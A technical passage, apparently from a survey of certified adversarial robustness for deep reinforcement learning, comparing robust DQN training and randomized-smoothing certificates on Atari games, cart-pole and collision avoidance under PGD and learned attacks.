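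At 3/255, both robust agents keep at least 97 per cent of their score in three of the four games, while the standard agent's score is already at its minimum. This is a large benefit at a radius that neither robust agent was trained on.

In Pong, SA-DQN is certified at every step against perturbations up to 1/255, but its score falls from 21 at 3/255 to −19.75 at 5/255. RADIAL-DQN lacks certificates at about a tenth of its steps, yet it scores 21 at both 3/255 and 5/255. The certification rate is the share of steps that pass the test at 1/255, and it doesn't measure how far beyond that radius the agent remains safe. Two agents with a rate of 1.000 can therefore have very different safe radii.

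RoadRunner is harder for both. At 5/255, SA-DQN loses 93 per cent of its score and RADIAL-DQN loses 46 per cent. In BankHeist and Freeway the two are close, but SA-DQN loses slightly less at 5/255. It loses 9 per cent in BankHeist and 8 per cent in Freeway, while RADIAL-DQN loses 12 per cent in each. RADIAL-DQN's advantage outside the ball therefore comes from the other two games.

Some robustness at these radii does not come from certified training. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested A3C, an algorithm that learns action probabilities directly, with a somewhat different network. Their A3C agent had no robust training and no certificates, yet it scored 21 in Pong at both 1/255 and 3/255 before falling to −17.85 at 5/255, almost the same pattern as SA-DQN. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that the network's max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small patch, absorb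 many small changes, and that A3C's more random training also helps. In RoadRunner, the A3C agent kept 90 per cent of its score at 1/255 but only 9 per cent at 3/255. Comparisons across radii are therefore informative only between agents with the same architecture, such as the DQNs in the table.

None of the robust scores at 5/255 comes with a proof, so they show only that one attack failed. Li and colleagues computed certification rates at the larger radii, and RADIAL-DQN's was 0 at 3/255 in all four games. At the same radius, SA-DQN with the convex relaxation still had certificates at 91 per cent of steps in Freeway and 41 per cent in BankHeist, but none in the other two games. At 5/255 it had none in any game.

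### Greedy and absolute worst-case reward

The last two columns give the most conflicting results for SA-DQN in RoadRunner, where they are 0 and 0.602. Oikarinen and colleagues computed the greedy worst-case reward by letting the agent play the game under the following rule.

1. Bound the Q-value of every action over the ball around the current observation.
2. Keep each action whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. The bounds can't rule these actions out.
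3. Among them, take the action with the lowest Q-value on the true observation.
4. Add the reward, move to the next state and return to step 1.

At a certified time step, only the preferred action survives step 2, so the agent plays normally. At any other time step, it plays the worst move the bounds allow. At SA-DQN's certification rate, a 1,000-step RoadRunner episode would include about 400 such moves. These moves also take the agent to screens it would not otherwise see, where the bounds may exclude even fewer actions. PGD does less damage because it has to find an actual image that changes the action, and it doesn't choose which action replaces the original.

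In Pong, by contrast, RADIAL-DQN has no certificate at about 106 of every 1,000 steps, but playing the worst possible move at each of them loses no points. The weight Qdiff should produce this result, since it allows overlap where the choice of action makes little difference, such as when the ball is far from the paddle.

Loose bounds can make the greedy reward too low. For example, in the two-pixel network at a radius of 0.10, the greedy rule takes action 2, although no image in the ball leads to that action. The greedy reward may also be too high, because the action with the lowest Q-value now doesn't always lead to the worst outcome later.

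The absolute worst-case reward removes the second error. It follows every action the bounds can't exclude at each step and returns the lowest total reward among the resulting games. If the game and the agent are deterministic, no adversary within the radius can push the score below this number. The computation grows exponentially with the length of the game, so Oikarinen and colleagues ran it only on a small task, reaching the first point in Freeway within 80 steps. The greedy and absolute results agreed in every episode at radii of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 grey levels. At 1.3 and 1.4 they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy result was too high in the other three. This is encouraging for a short task with one reward, but in a full game of RoadRunner an early mistake can affect many more later steps.

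### The weakness of untargeted PGD

The greedy rewards in the table are for 1/255. At 3/255 and 5/255, the evidence comes from untargeted PGD, which doesn't choose the replacement action and may even correct one of the agent's mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues noticed some scores rising, including RADIAL-DQN's in Freeway, which goes from 33.2 to 33.4 as the attack grows from 0 to 3/255. The standard errors are 0.19 and 0.13, so this rise could easily be chance.

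Running PGD for more steps doesn't solve the problem. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) increased the number of steps from 10 to 50, and the robust agents' scores did not fall any further.

However, the scores can depend heavily on the attack. Li and colleagues attacked the agents with both PGD and MinBest, the one-step gradient attack of Huang and colleagues. The table gives scores at 5/255 under PGD and then under MinBest, for agents trained at 1/255. It includes two later agents, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN, which the following sections explain. SA-DQN is the version with the convex relaxation.

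| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | −20.8 / −21.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| SA-DQN | −19.6 / −9.5 | 27.7 / 29.2 | 1,030 / 1,051 | 3,074 / 12,324 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 / 4.9 | 29.0 / 31.2 | 1,093 / 733 | 23,248 / 25,434 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.6 / 20.9 | 29.0 / 29.0 | 1,094 / 1,041 | 6,538 / 15,050 |
| CAR-DQN | 21.0 / 21.0 | 27.6 / 31.0 | 1,191 / 1,234 | 15,592 / 21,102 |

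In Pong at 5/255, RADIAL-DQN's score falls from perfect under PGD to 4.9 under MinBest, which is still a narrow win on average. In BankHeist, MinBest also lowers RADIAL-DQN's score about twice as much as PGD does. But in RoadRunner, PGD lowers SA-DQN's score more than MinBest does. Since neither attack is always stronger, a score under either one is only an upper limit on what the agent would score against the strongest possible attack.

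The PGD scores for SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN closely match those of Oikarinen and colleagues, but this may not be independent confirmation. The 2024 paper describes training the agents with the official code. The extended version, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, reports the same scores but describes the SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN agents as officially released models. If they were the released models, the agreement shows that the measurements are repeatable, but not that a newly trained RADIAL-DQN would do equally well. The close match also supports the earlier table's BankHeist score of 1,182.5 at 5/255. An appendix by Oikarinen and colleagues instead gives 1,348, the same number as at 3/255.

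### WocaR-DQN and learned attackers

Liang and colleagues object more generally that SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN try to keep the agent's action from changing, but don't teach the agent to avoid states where a changed action would do more harm. In their example, an agent can take two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. The routes are equally good without an attack, but a single wrong step on the dangerous one is fatal.

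This distinction matters outside the certified ball, where actions do change. An agent that has stayed away from danger can tolerate some of those changes.

WocaR-DQN, short for worst-case-aware robust DQN, therefore learns a second set of Q-values that describe the reward under attack. Their training target is

y = r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Qw(s′, a′)

where Qw is the worst-attack value and A(s′) contains the actions that IBP can't rule out in the next state. The ordinary Bellman target takes the maximum over all actions instead. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the next state offers two actions with worst-attack values of 10 and 2. If the bounds exclude the bad action, the target is 10.9. If they don't, it is 2.98, and the agent learns that this state is risky. The network that chooses the actions trains on a mixture of ordinary and worst-attack values.

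Like SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN penalises changes of action, but it weights each state by the difference between the state's highest and lowest Q-values. In Pong, Liang and colleagues found that this weight was high when the ball was close to the agent's paddle and low when the choice of action hardly mattered. The worst-attack values resemble the greedy worst-case reward, but the agent learns them from stored transitions and uses them during training, whereas the greedy reward serves only to evaluate a finished agent.

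Liang and colleagues tested the agents with PGD, MinBest and a learned attacker, PA-AD. PA-AD is itself a reinforcement learning agent, trained for 5 million frames to reduce the victim's total reward, so unlike PGD it can plan ahead. According to *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), such an attacker selects the worst action for the victim in the current state, then uses a targeted gradient step to search for an image that triggers that action.

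The next table shows scores at 3/255 under PGD and then under the learned attacker. Liang and colleagues trained all of these agents themselves, using the original settings for SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN, with a training radius of 1/255.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | −21.0 / −19.0 | 0.0 / 4.7 | 0 / 102 | 0 / 203 |
| SA-DQN | 21.0 / 18.7 | 30.0 / 9.5 | 1,176 / 489 | 20,678 / 5,516 |
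| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 / 13.2 | 33.2 / 10.8 | 1,176 / 508 | 38,576 / 1,290 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21.0 / 19.7 | 31.4 / 12.3 | 1,214 / 754 | 38,720 / 8,239 |

The learned attacker removes most of the apparent robustness in Freeway and RoadRunner. In RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN's score drops from 38,576 under PGD to 1,290 under the learned attacker, about 3 per cent of its clean score. SA-DQN, which looked much weaker under PGD, keeps more. Scores vary greatly between episodes, with standard deviations of about 4,000 for RADIAL-DQN and 4,700 for SA-DQN, but RADIAL-DQN no longer has the clear lead it had under PGD. WocaR-DQN does best in all four games, though it loses 81 per cent of its score in RoadRunner.

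Some of these results are hard to reconcile with certificates reported elsewhere. At 1/255, inside the trained ball, the learned attacker reduced SA-DQN's score in Freeway from 30.0 to 20.1. Zhang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues both reported a certification rate of 1.000 for SA-DQN in this game, and no attack within the radius can change a certified action. Either the SA-DQN that Liang and colleagues trained lacked certificates at many steps, or the attack went beyond its stated radius. Either way, Liang and colleagues' results don't directly measure the robustness of the agents in the earlier tables.

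The MinBest results conflict as well. For RADIAL-DQN in RoadRunner at 3/255, Liang and colleagues report 8,476 and Li and colleagues report 42,036. For the standard DQN at 1/255, Liang and colleagues report 14,962 and Li and colleagues report 0. Li and colleagues note that the official WocaR-DQN code prepares the games differently, and they trained their own WocaR-DQN at 1/255 in the same environment as the other agents. It scored 19,386 in RoadRunner under PGD at 3/255, half of what Liang and colleagues report for their version.

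Despite these conflicts, in both papers SA-DQN with the convex relaxation, RADIAL-DQN and WocaR-DQN all scored higher than the standard DQN at 3/255, in every game and under every attack. Robust training at 1/255 therefore helps at three times that radius, but how much depends on the attack, and under the strongest one the remaining score in RoadRunner is small.

### CAR-DQN

Li and colleagues built CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust DQN) on their consistency assumption, which says that the truly optimal action is the same throughout the ball. The extended 2025 version of the paper moves this condition into the definition of the decision problem. If the condition holds, a perfectly trained DQN would already be robust, so the question is why real ones are so fragile.

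Li and colleagues blame the way training measures error. The usual DQN loss averages over states, so it can be small even if the Q-values are badly wrong on a few images. They construct an environment in which Q-values with an arbitrarily small average error lead to good actions in almost every state, yet nearly every state has a harmful image close to it. If the largest error is small, harmful images exist only near the boundary between two actions.

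CAR-DQN's loss therefore looks for the worst error in the ball around each remembered state:

L = Σ over i of αᵢ · max over ŝ in B(sᵢ) of | yᵢ − Q(ŝ, aᵢ; θ) |

Here yᵢ is the usual target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and the weight αᵢ grows exponentially with the error of transition i. Suppose the target is 10.9 and the Q-value ranges from 9.5 to 11 over the ball. The worst error is then 1.4, at the image with the lowest Q-value. If another transition in the batch has a worst error of 0.4, the two weights are about 0.73 and 0.27.

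RADIAL-DQN and SA-DQN protect whichever action the network currently ranks highest, even if it is a mistake. CAR-DQN instead pulls the Q-value at every image in the ball towards the same target, so robustness and ordinary learning share an objective. This works well at 1/255, where CAR-DQN scored 49,398 in RoadRunner without an attack and 49,456 under PGD, the highest scores of the agents trained with bounds.

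The experiments support part of the theory. With an ordinary average or squared error, the agents scored −21 in Pong and 0 in RoadRunner under PGD. Li and colleagues also trained a version that takes the worst image in each ball and then averages over the batch, which scored 20.7 in Pong and 36,760 in RoadRunner. Most of the benefit thus comes from searching each ball for the worst image, and a smaller part from concentrating on the worst transitions.

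Li and colleagues claim a guarantee only for attacks at the radius used in training. Even that guarantee assumes the ideal loss, and in practice the trained agent had certificates at only 76 per cent of its steps in RoadRunner. They leave to later work the question of whether training at a small radius could guarantee robustness at a larger one, which they call a very significant problem.

CAR-DQN's results at larger radii are mixed. At 5/255, it is the only agent with a perfect score in Pong under both PGD and MinBest, and it is the best in BankHeist. In RoadRunner it does worse than RADIAL-DQN (28,588 against 42,162 under PGD at 3/255), as both versions of the paper acknowledge. A variant of CAR-DQN trained with PGD instead of bounds is much weaker far from the trained radius, scoring 16.8 in Pong under PGD at 3/255 and −21 at 5/255.

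### Bounds, margin or loss

Li and colleagues attribute RADIAL-DQN's strength at large radii to its loose IBP bounds and positive margin, which make its penalty stricter than necessary. Loose bounds could well have this effect because, as in the two-pixel network, an agent they certify at 1/255 may be safe some way beyond that radius.

Oikarinen and colleagues also trained RADIAL-DQN with tighter bounds of the kind SA-DQN uses, and SA-DQN with plain IBP, which gives looser bounds. In Pong at 5/255, RADIAL-DQN still scored 21 and SA-DQN still collapsed to −20.65, so the loss function, not the bounding method, explains the contrast between the two agents in that game. Looser bounds do seem to help in Freeway, where RADIAL-DQN lost 12 per cent of its score at 5/255 with IBP and 24 per cent with the tighter bounds. In RoadRunner it lost nearly the same share with either method, 46 and 48 per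 cent. CAR-DQN and WocaR-DQN also use IBP, so loose bounds alone can't explain why RADIAL-DQN beats them there.

The evidence that the margin matters is weaker. With η at a quarter of Qdiff instead of half, RADIAL-DQN lost 45 per cent of its RoadRunner score at 5/255, about the same share as before, although its clean score was less than half as high. When Li and colleagues repeated this test, the agent lost only 8 per cent, from an even lower clean score of 14,678. Such a large difference between two attempts at the same experiment suggests that chance in training matters as much as the margin.

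### Training at the larger radius instead

An agent likely to face perturbations of 5/255 can also be trained at that radius. Li and colleagues trained one this way in RoadRunner. The scores are for PGD attacks.

| Agent | Training radius | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL-DQN | 1/255 | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 3/255 | 34,656 | 35,094 | 35,082 | 32,770 |
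| RADIAL-DQN | 5/255 | 35,160 | 36,158 | 36,732 | 34,826 |
| CAR-DQN | 1/255 | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 |
| CAR-DQN | 3/255 | 47,348 | 46,284 | 43,578 | 27,060 |
| CAR-DQN | 5/255 | 42,545 | 43,230 | 37,845 | 39,235 |

Under attacks at 5/255, training at 5/255 instead of 1/255 raises RADIAL-DQN's score by half and multiplies CAR-DQN's by 2.5. Robustness that carries over from training at 1/255 is therefore a poor substitute for training at the attack radius. However, training at the larger radius lowers RADIAL-DQN's clean score by 24 per cent and CAR-DQN's by 14 per cent.

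Training at a larger radius can also lower the score by more than the added robustness saves. Under attack at 3/255, the RADIAL-DQN trained at 1/255 scores 42,162, more than the one trained at 3/255. It loses a larger share of its score, but its score without an attack is much higher. These results cover PGD and MinBest in one game, and the learned attacker might change the order again.

### Unseen levels and the authors' own limits

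Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether robustness carries over to new levels in ProcGen, a set of games that generates its levels automatically. They used PPO agents with a much larger network, so the results don't concern Q-networks. The agents trained on 200 levels at a radius of 1/255 and then played levels from the full range of the game. In Fruitbot, a standard PPO agent's score on these levels fell from 26.1 to 8.5 under PGD at 5/255, while the RADIAL agent's fell from 26.1 to 25.8. Robustness to pixel attacks thus extended to new levels in Fruitbot, and the pattern was similar in CoinRun and Jumper. Without an attack, the RADIAL agents scored the same as the standard agents on the new levels in two games and slightly lower in Jumper.

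The authors avoid the term "certified defense" and say that their work addresses only one kind of robustness, to norm-bounded perturbations. They say the method doesn't address changing environment conditions, and warn that words such as "certified" and "robustness" can sound very convincing to people who don't know the limits of the training behind them. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) studies one such change, in which an attacker alters the environment's initial state. It argues that SA-DQN's framework, RADIAL and WocaR were designed for a different kind of attack and would therefore struggle to resist this one.

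## Certificates computed while the agent acts: worst-case action choice and random smoothing

SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN and their successors are trained to be robust. Other methods start from a trained DQN and do extra computation each time it acts. One method bounds the Q-value of every action and takes the action with the highest lower bound. Another, random smoothing, adds noise to many copies of the screen and combines the network's outputs. Both methods produce certificates during play, but these apply to the modified agent, which may act differently from the original DQN even when the screen is unaltered.

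### Choosing the best worst case

If an adversary can move the observation by at most ε from the true state, the true state must lie within ε of the observation. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this symmetry to choose actions. For each action, their method CARRL computes a lower bound on the Q-value over the ball around the observation ŝ. It then takes

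a = the action with the highest Q_low(ŝ, a)

Suppose two actions have Q-values of 10 and 9 at the observation. Within the ball, the first could fall to 2, while the second never falls below 8. An ordinary DQN takes the first action, but CARRL takes the second because its worst-case value is higher. CARRL's rule always selects an action, whereas a failed action certificate doesn't identify which action to take instead.

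The lower bound comes from a linear relaxation of the network, similar to the one in SA-DQN. It turns each Q-value's bound into a linear function A·s + Γ of the inputs, and the minimum of that function over the ball is

Q_low(ŝ, a) = A·ŝ + Γ − Σ over i of εᵢ · |Aᵢ|

Each input i can have its own radius εᵢ, so a robot can treat another vehicle's position as uncertain and its own goal as exact.

The accompanying certificate limits how much the chosen action can lose:

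best Q-value at the true state − Q-value of the chosen action there ≤ highest Q_high(ŝ, a) − Q_low(ŝ, chosen action)

Here Q_high is the matching upper bound. If the highest upper bound in the example is 12, the chosen action is at most 12 − 8 = 4 worse than the best action, even though the true state is unknown.

This limit can be much larger than the true worst loss. In the two-pixel network of the first section, no image within a radius of 0.04 changes the best action, so the true loss is 0. But the preferred action's Q-value ranges from 1.38 to 1.62 over that ball, so the limit is 0.24. At a radius of 0.20, the limit is 1.2, while the true worst loss is 0.05. As with separate bounds on each Q-value, the highest and lowest values may come from different images.

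The certificate also describes the network's Q-values, which may be wrong. Everett and colleagues assume that training has found the optimal values. If every estimate could be off by up to α, they would widen each bound by α. The limit on the loss would then grow by 2α, but the agent would still choose the same action.

### Cart-pole and collision avoidance

In the cart-pole task, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and scores one point per time step, up to 200. Everett and colleagues trained a DQN with two layers of four units on exact readings of position, speed, angle and angular speed. An attack that could change each reading by 0.075 cut its average score from 200 to 105. Uniform random noise of up to 0.5, more than six times as large, cut it only to 145. CARRL, with an assumed radius of 0.1, raised the score under the 0.075 attack back to 200.

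In the collision-avoidance task, a simulated robot moves at one metre per second and picks one of 11 changes of heading, up to 30 degrees to either side. It earns 1 for reaching its goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 if it runs out of time. Only the measured position of the other agent was uncertain. As the assumed radius increased, the robot collided less often under both attacks and noise. The benefit was greatest for the largest perturbations, 0.23 metres for the attack and 0.5 metres for the noise.

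A robot can avoid collisions by running away and never reaching its goal, so fewer collisions don't always mean better performance. The reward rose with the assumed radius only up to about 0.1 metres and dropped sharply beyond about 0.2. At an assumed radius of 2 metres, the robot ran away from an obstacle even though it measured the obstacle's position perfectly.

Everett and colleagues offer two explanations for this excess caution. First, the relaxation becomes looser as the ball grows. In one large ball, the lowest Q-value they found by sampling was 0.3, while the certified lower bound was 0.16. Second, cautious moves take the robot to places it rarely saw in training, where its Q-values are unreliable. The looseness seems to matter little at radii below 0.1, where the agent chose the same action on more than 99 per cent of steps when they replaced the fast bounds with tighter, slower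 ones.

### When the assumed radius is wrong

The radius the agent assumes may differ from the one the adversary uses. If the assumed radius is too large, the certificate still holds, because the larger ball contains the smaller one, but the agent acts more cautiously than it needs to. If the assumed radius is too small, the true state may lie outside the assumed ball, in which case the certificate guarantees nothing.

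The experiments show partial protection when the assumed radius is smaller than the real one. In cart-pole and collision avoidance, scores under attack generally rose as the assumed radius grew from zero towards the real one, so an underestimate was usually better than no protection. The best assumed radius was close to the attack's real radius. For uniform noise, the best assumed radius was smaller than the largest possible error, because noise usually stays inside the ball, while the attack always goes to the edge.

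Everett and colleagues tested CARRL with a one-step gradient attack designed to push an ordinary DQN towards its lowest-valued action. CARRL chooses actions by lower bounds on their values, and an adversary who knew this could target those bounds instead. The scores outside the assumed ball are therefore optimistic.

If a sensor's error is normally distributed, no finite radius covers every possible error. Everett and colleagues suggest a radius of two standard deviations, which covers the error in a single reading about 95 per cent of the time. Cart-pole has four readings, and if their errors are independent, all four are within two standard deviations only about 83 per cent of the time.

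Protecting a robot against observation errors sometimes also helps when another agent behaves in a way that training did not include. Everett and colleagues tested this by giving the robot perfect measurements and making the other agent steer towards it. A robot that assumed some error in the other agent's position kept a greater distance and collided less. Its reward improved less than it did under false observations, and no certificate covers the other agent's new behaviour, because that changes the environment's dynamics rather than the robot's observations.

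CARRL was also tested on a visible change in Pong. The adversary moved the ball down by up to seven pixels in the original 210 by 160 frame, so an ordinary DQN placed its paddle too low. CARRL was given the form of this attack. It tried every possible true position of the ball, ran the network on each resulting image and chose the action with the best worst-case value. Even for a shift of up to seven pixels, this takes only eight images. Over 50 games per setting, the score again peaked when the assumed shift was about equal to the real one. The method works because the list of possible images is short and complete, and it gives no protection against an adversary who uses a different attack.

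### Averaging over noise

Wu and colleagues describe CARRL as suitable only for low-dimensional environments. Their own method, CROP, uses random smoothing, which treats the network as a black box and avoids bounding its layers. At each step, it adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and averages the Q-values:

Q̃(s, a) = E[ Q(s + Δ, a) ],  where Δ is the noise

The agent takes the action with the highest average. Averaging limits what an adversary can do. If the alteration to an image is small compared with σ, the noisy copies of the original and altered images overlap heavily, so their averages can't differ much.

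To turn this into a radius, CROP rescales each average to lie between 0 and 1:

p(a) = ( Q̃(s, a) − V_min ) / ( V_max − V_min )

where V_min and V_max are the smallest and largest values the network can output. If a₁ has the highest average and a₂ the second highest, the action can't change within a distance of

r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹( p(a₁) ) − Φ⁻¹( p(a₂) ) ]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. More noise increases the factor σ but tends to bring the two averages closer, so the best amount of noise depends on the game. Wu and colleagues found that agents in Freeway tolerated noise up to σ = 1, while most methods in Pong needed a σ between 0.01 and 0.03.

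They applied this to DQNs designed by other researchers. In Freeway, RADIAL-DQN had the largest certified radius at every noise level, and in Pong, SA-DQN with the convex relaxation did best. More noise increased the certified radius of standard DQNs by almost nothing. In Pong, the radius rose and fell periodically for all methods. Frames in which the ball flies towards the paddle were among the more secure.

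The averages cannot be computed exactly, so CROP estimates them from random samples and subtracts an allowance for sampling error. The resulting radius holds with a chosen confidence level, unlike an IBP certificate, which holds with certainty.

### The output range and S-DQN

*Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) shows that the CROP radius depends strongly on the range of the Q-values. If the averaged Q-values are 3 and −3, σ is 0.1, and the agent uses 100 samples at 95 per cent confidence, the radius is 0.007 for a range of −10 to 10 and 0.086 for a range of −3.5 to 3.5. CROP estimates the range from states it has visited, and Sun and colleagues object that an estimate that is too narrow makes the radius too large. The objection is only partly right, because CROP clips each sampled Q-value to the estimated range before averaging. The radius is therefore valid, but only for an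 agent that acts on the clipped averages.

Sun and colleagues also found that many DQNs play badly once smoothed. With σ = 0.1 in Pong, smoothed versions of SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN and WocaR-DQN all scored −21 without an attack. In Freeway, these three and a standard DQN all scored 22.2, with the same spread of 2.2 between episodes. Four different networks are unlikely to match so exactly through skill, so the noise probably made all four choose the same action on every frame.

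Their own agent, S-DQN, places a denoising network in front of an existing DQN. The Q-network stays fixed while the denoiser learns to restore the original image and to make the Q-network's Q-values match the usual DQN target.

1. Make a number of noisy copies of the screen.
2. Pass each copy through the denoiser and the Q-network.
3. Count which action has the highest Q-value on each copy.
4. Take the action with the most votes.

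The vote shares already lie between 0 and 1, so they can replace p(a₁) and p(a₂) in the radius formula without estimating the range. S-DQN built on RADIAL-DQN had certified radii of 0.104 in Pong, 0.113 in Freeway and 0.058 in RoadRunner. S-DQN built on a standard DQN had radii between 0.050 and 0.077.

In the same comparison, CROP gave RADIAL-DQN a radius of 0 in all three games, although Wu and colleagues had found it the most robust agent in Freeway. The number of samples may explain much of the conflict. Wu and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per frame, while Sun and colleagues used 100. With 100 copies, the allowance for sampling error is so large that CROP certifies nothing unless two average Q-values differ by more than 24 per cent of the full output range. With 10,000, the required difference is 2.4 per cent. Vote shares meet the stricter threshold easily, since one action can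 win nearly all the votes even if its Q-value is only slightly higher.

Even 100 copies slow the agent down. In Pong, S-DQN took 0.115 seconds per step with 100 copies, 0.009 with five and 0.004 with one. Five copies were enough to score 20.4 without an attack, but certificates need far more.

### Comparing l2 and l-infinity radii

The radii from random smoothing use the l2 norm, which is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change:

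length = √( sum over pixels of the squared changes )

If all 7,056 pixels of an 84 by 84 image change by ε, this length is √7,056 × ε, or 84ε. One grey level therefore gives the length of 0.33 from the first section:

84 × 1/255 ≈ 0.33

An l2 certificate needs at least this radius to cover the whole l-infinity ball used to train SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN. If the network receives four frames at once, the factor is 168 and the required radius is 0.66.

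S-DQN's radius of 0.104 in Pong is too small to cover a change of one grey level (1/255) in every pixel of a frame. It allows each pixel to change by only 0.104/84, about a third of a grey level, when the change is spread evenly. But it allows a single pixel to change by about 27 grey levels if the others stay the same, which a certificate at 1/255 would not cover. Each kind of certificate therefore covers some images that the other doesn't.

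The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100 noisy copies vote for the same action, the allowance for sampling error limits the radius to 1.16σ, which is 0.116 at σ = 0.1. S-DQN on top of RADIAL-DQN comes close to this ceiling in Freeway and RoadRunner, where σ was 0.05, so its true safe radius there could be larger. Certifying a radius of 0.33 at σ = 0.1 would require about six million copies to agree on each frame with the statistical bound that Sun and colleagues use, or about 6,000 with an exact binomial bound.

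### Ordinary PGD aims at the wrong agent

Wu and colleagues tested their smoothed agents with PGD. Sun and colleagues found that this attack makes such agents look safer than they are. Ordinary PGD computes its gradient on an image without noise, but a smoothed agent chooses its action using noisy images, where the gradient may point in a different direction. Sun and colleagues' version, S-PGD, adds fresh noise before each gradient step and tries to lower the probability of the action the smoothed agent prefers.

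The table shows the scores of S-DQN built on a standard DQN. The attacks may change each pixel by up to 0.05, or nearly 13 grey levels.

| Game | No attack | Ordinary PGD | S-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

In Freeway, ordinary PGD appears almost harmless, while S-PGD lowers the score by 81 per cent. Averaged over the three games, ordinary PGD lowers the score by 24 per cent and S-PGD by 62 per cent. The learned attacker PA-AD also becomes stronger when it accounts for the noise, lowering the Freeway score to 13.0 instead of 19.8. Wu and colleagues measured how tight CROP's reward bounds were by comparing them with scores under PGD, and a stronger attack could bring those scores closer to the bounds.

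### S-DQN far outside its certified radius

Sun and colleagues attacked agents at l-infinity radii from 0.01 to 0.05. An attack that changes every pixel by 0.03 has an l2 length of 2.5, about 24 times S-DQN's best certified radius in Pong, so no certificate applies. The table gives scores with no attack and with attacks at radii of 0.03 and 0.05. They attacked the smoothed agents with S-PGD and the others with PGD.

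| Agent | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 21.0 / −21.0 / −21.0 | 30.0 / 20.4 / 18.8 | 46,680 / 780 / 100 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 / −20.2 / −21.0 | 32.6 / 22.8 / 21.0 | 39,620 / 15,500 / 620 |
| S-DQN on a standard DQN | 20.4 / 20.2 / 18.4 | 34.0 / 28.0 / 6.6 | 47,480 / 0 / 0 |
| S-DQN on RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 / 21.0 / 20.8 | 33.0 / 32.6 / 32.0 | 39,380 / 25,640 / 13,020 |

In the previous section's experiments, RADIAL-DQN kept a perfect Pong score at 5/255, or about 0.02. Here it loses nearly every point at 0.03, so its robustness outside the ball ends abruptly in this game, between five and eight grey levels. In Freeway its scores level off at about 21, close to what the smoothed agents earned, apparently by pressing one button, so RADIAL-DQN may be doing something similar.

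Smoothing a standard DQN helps greatly in Pong but fails in RoadRunner, where RADIAL-DQN without smoothing does much better at 0.03. Smoothed RADIAL-DQN is the strongest agent in the table under attack. Under noise-aware PA-AD at 0.05, it scored 14.0 in Pong, 32.0 in Freeway and 11,220 in RoadRunner. Training inside an l-infinity ball and smoothing with a denoiser seem to complement each other, though each score averages only five episodes.

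More noise extends the protection but lowers the score when there is no attack. In Freeway, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.15 increased the score of S-DQN on a standard DQN from 6.6 to 20.2 under an attack of size 0.05, but reduced its score without an attack from 34.0 to 26.4.

### Three bounds on the total reward

CROP also gives three lower bounds on the total reward of an episode, all assuming an adversary who can change each observation by at most ε in l2 norm.

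The **expectation bound** starts from the average score of an agent that acts on one noisy copy per step. It subtracts

( J_max − J_min ) / σ · √(2/π) · ε · √H

where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest possible scores and H is the number of steps. In Pong, scores range over 42 points. With σ = 0.1, 2,500 steps and ε = 0.001, the formula subtracts 16.8 points. At ε = 0.0025 it subtracts all 42, which makes the bound useless.

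The **percentile bound** uses the distribution of noisy scores and is much tighter. The median score under attack can't be lower than the score at percentile

p′ = Φ( −ε√H / σ )

among noisy games without an attack. For the same Pong setting with ε = 0.001, p′ is 31 per cent. If 69 per cent of the noisy games end with at least 18 points, the median under attack is at least 18.

The **absolute bound** applies to the agent that averages Q-values. Computing it requires additional radii for the third-best action, the fourth-best and so on, which determine the actions an adversary can trigger at each step. A search then follows every game those actions could produce and returns the lowest reward. The method resembles the absolute worst-case reward of Oikarinen and colleagues but uses smoothing instead of IBP. Both require a deterministic game. In Freeway, the bound equalled the score under PGD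 over a wide range of ε. In Pong, the bound was above zero only for small perturbations and little noise.

Wu and colleagues found agents that scored the same under PGD attacks but had very different certified rewards. The leading agents ranked similarly under the action and reward certificates, with RADIAL-DQN ahead in Freeway and SA-DQN in Pong.

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) points out that CROP covers only adversaries who don't adapt. An adaptive adversary watches the agent's noisy observations and past moves before choosing the next perturbation. Kumar, Levine and Feizi had already extended smoothing to such adversaries, at least for the expected reward, by proving that the worst case is no worse than using the entire budget on one coordinate of the first observation.

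### How small the certified budgets are

Sun and colleagues calculated the percentile bound for S-DQN from 1,000 noisy games of 2,500 steps each. When S-DQN was built on a standard DQN, its certified score in Pong was 18 at ε = 0.001 and 14 at ε = 0.005. At the same two values of ε, it was 31 and 28 in Freeway, and 32,215 and 18,001 in RoadRunner. SA-DQN smoothed without a denoiser had a certified score of −21 in Pong and about 20 in Freeway, though the Freeway score is less impressive if the agent pressed the same button throughout.

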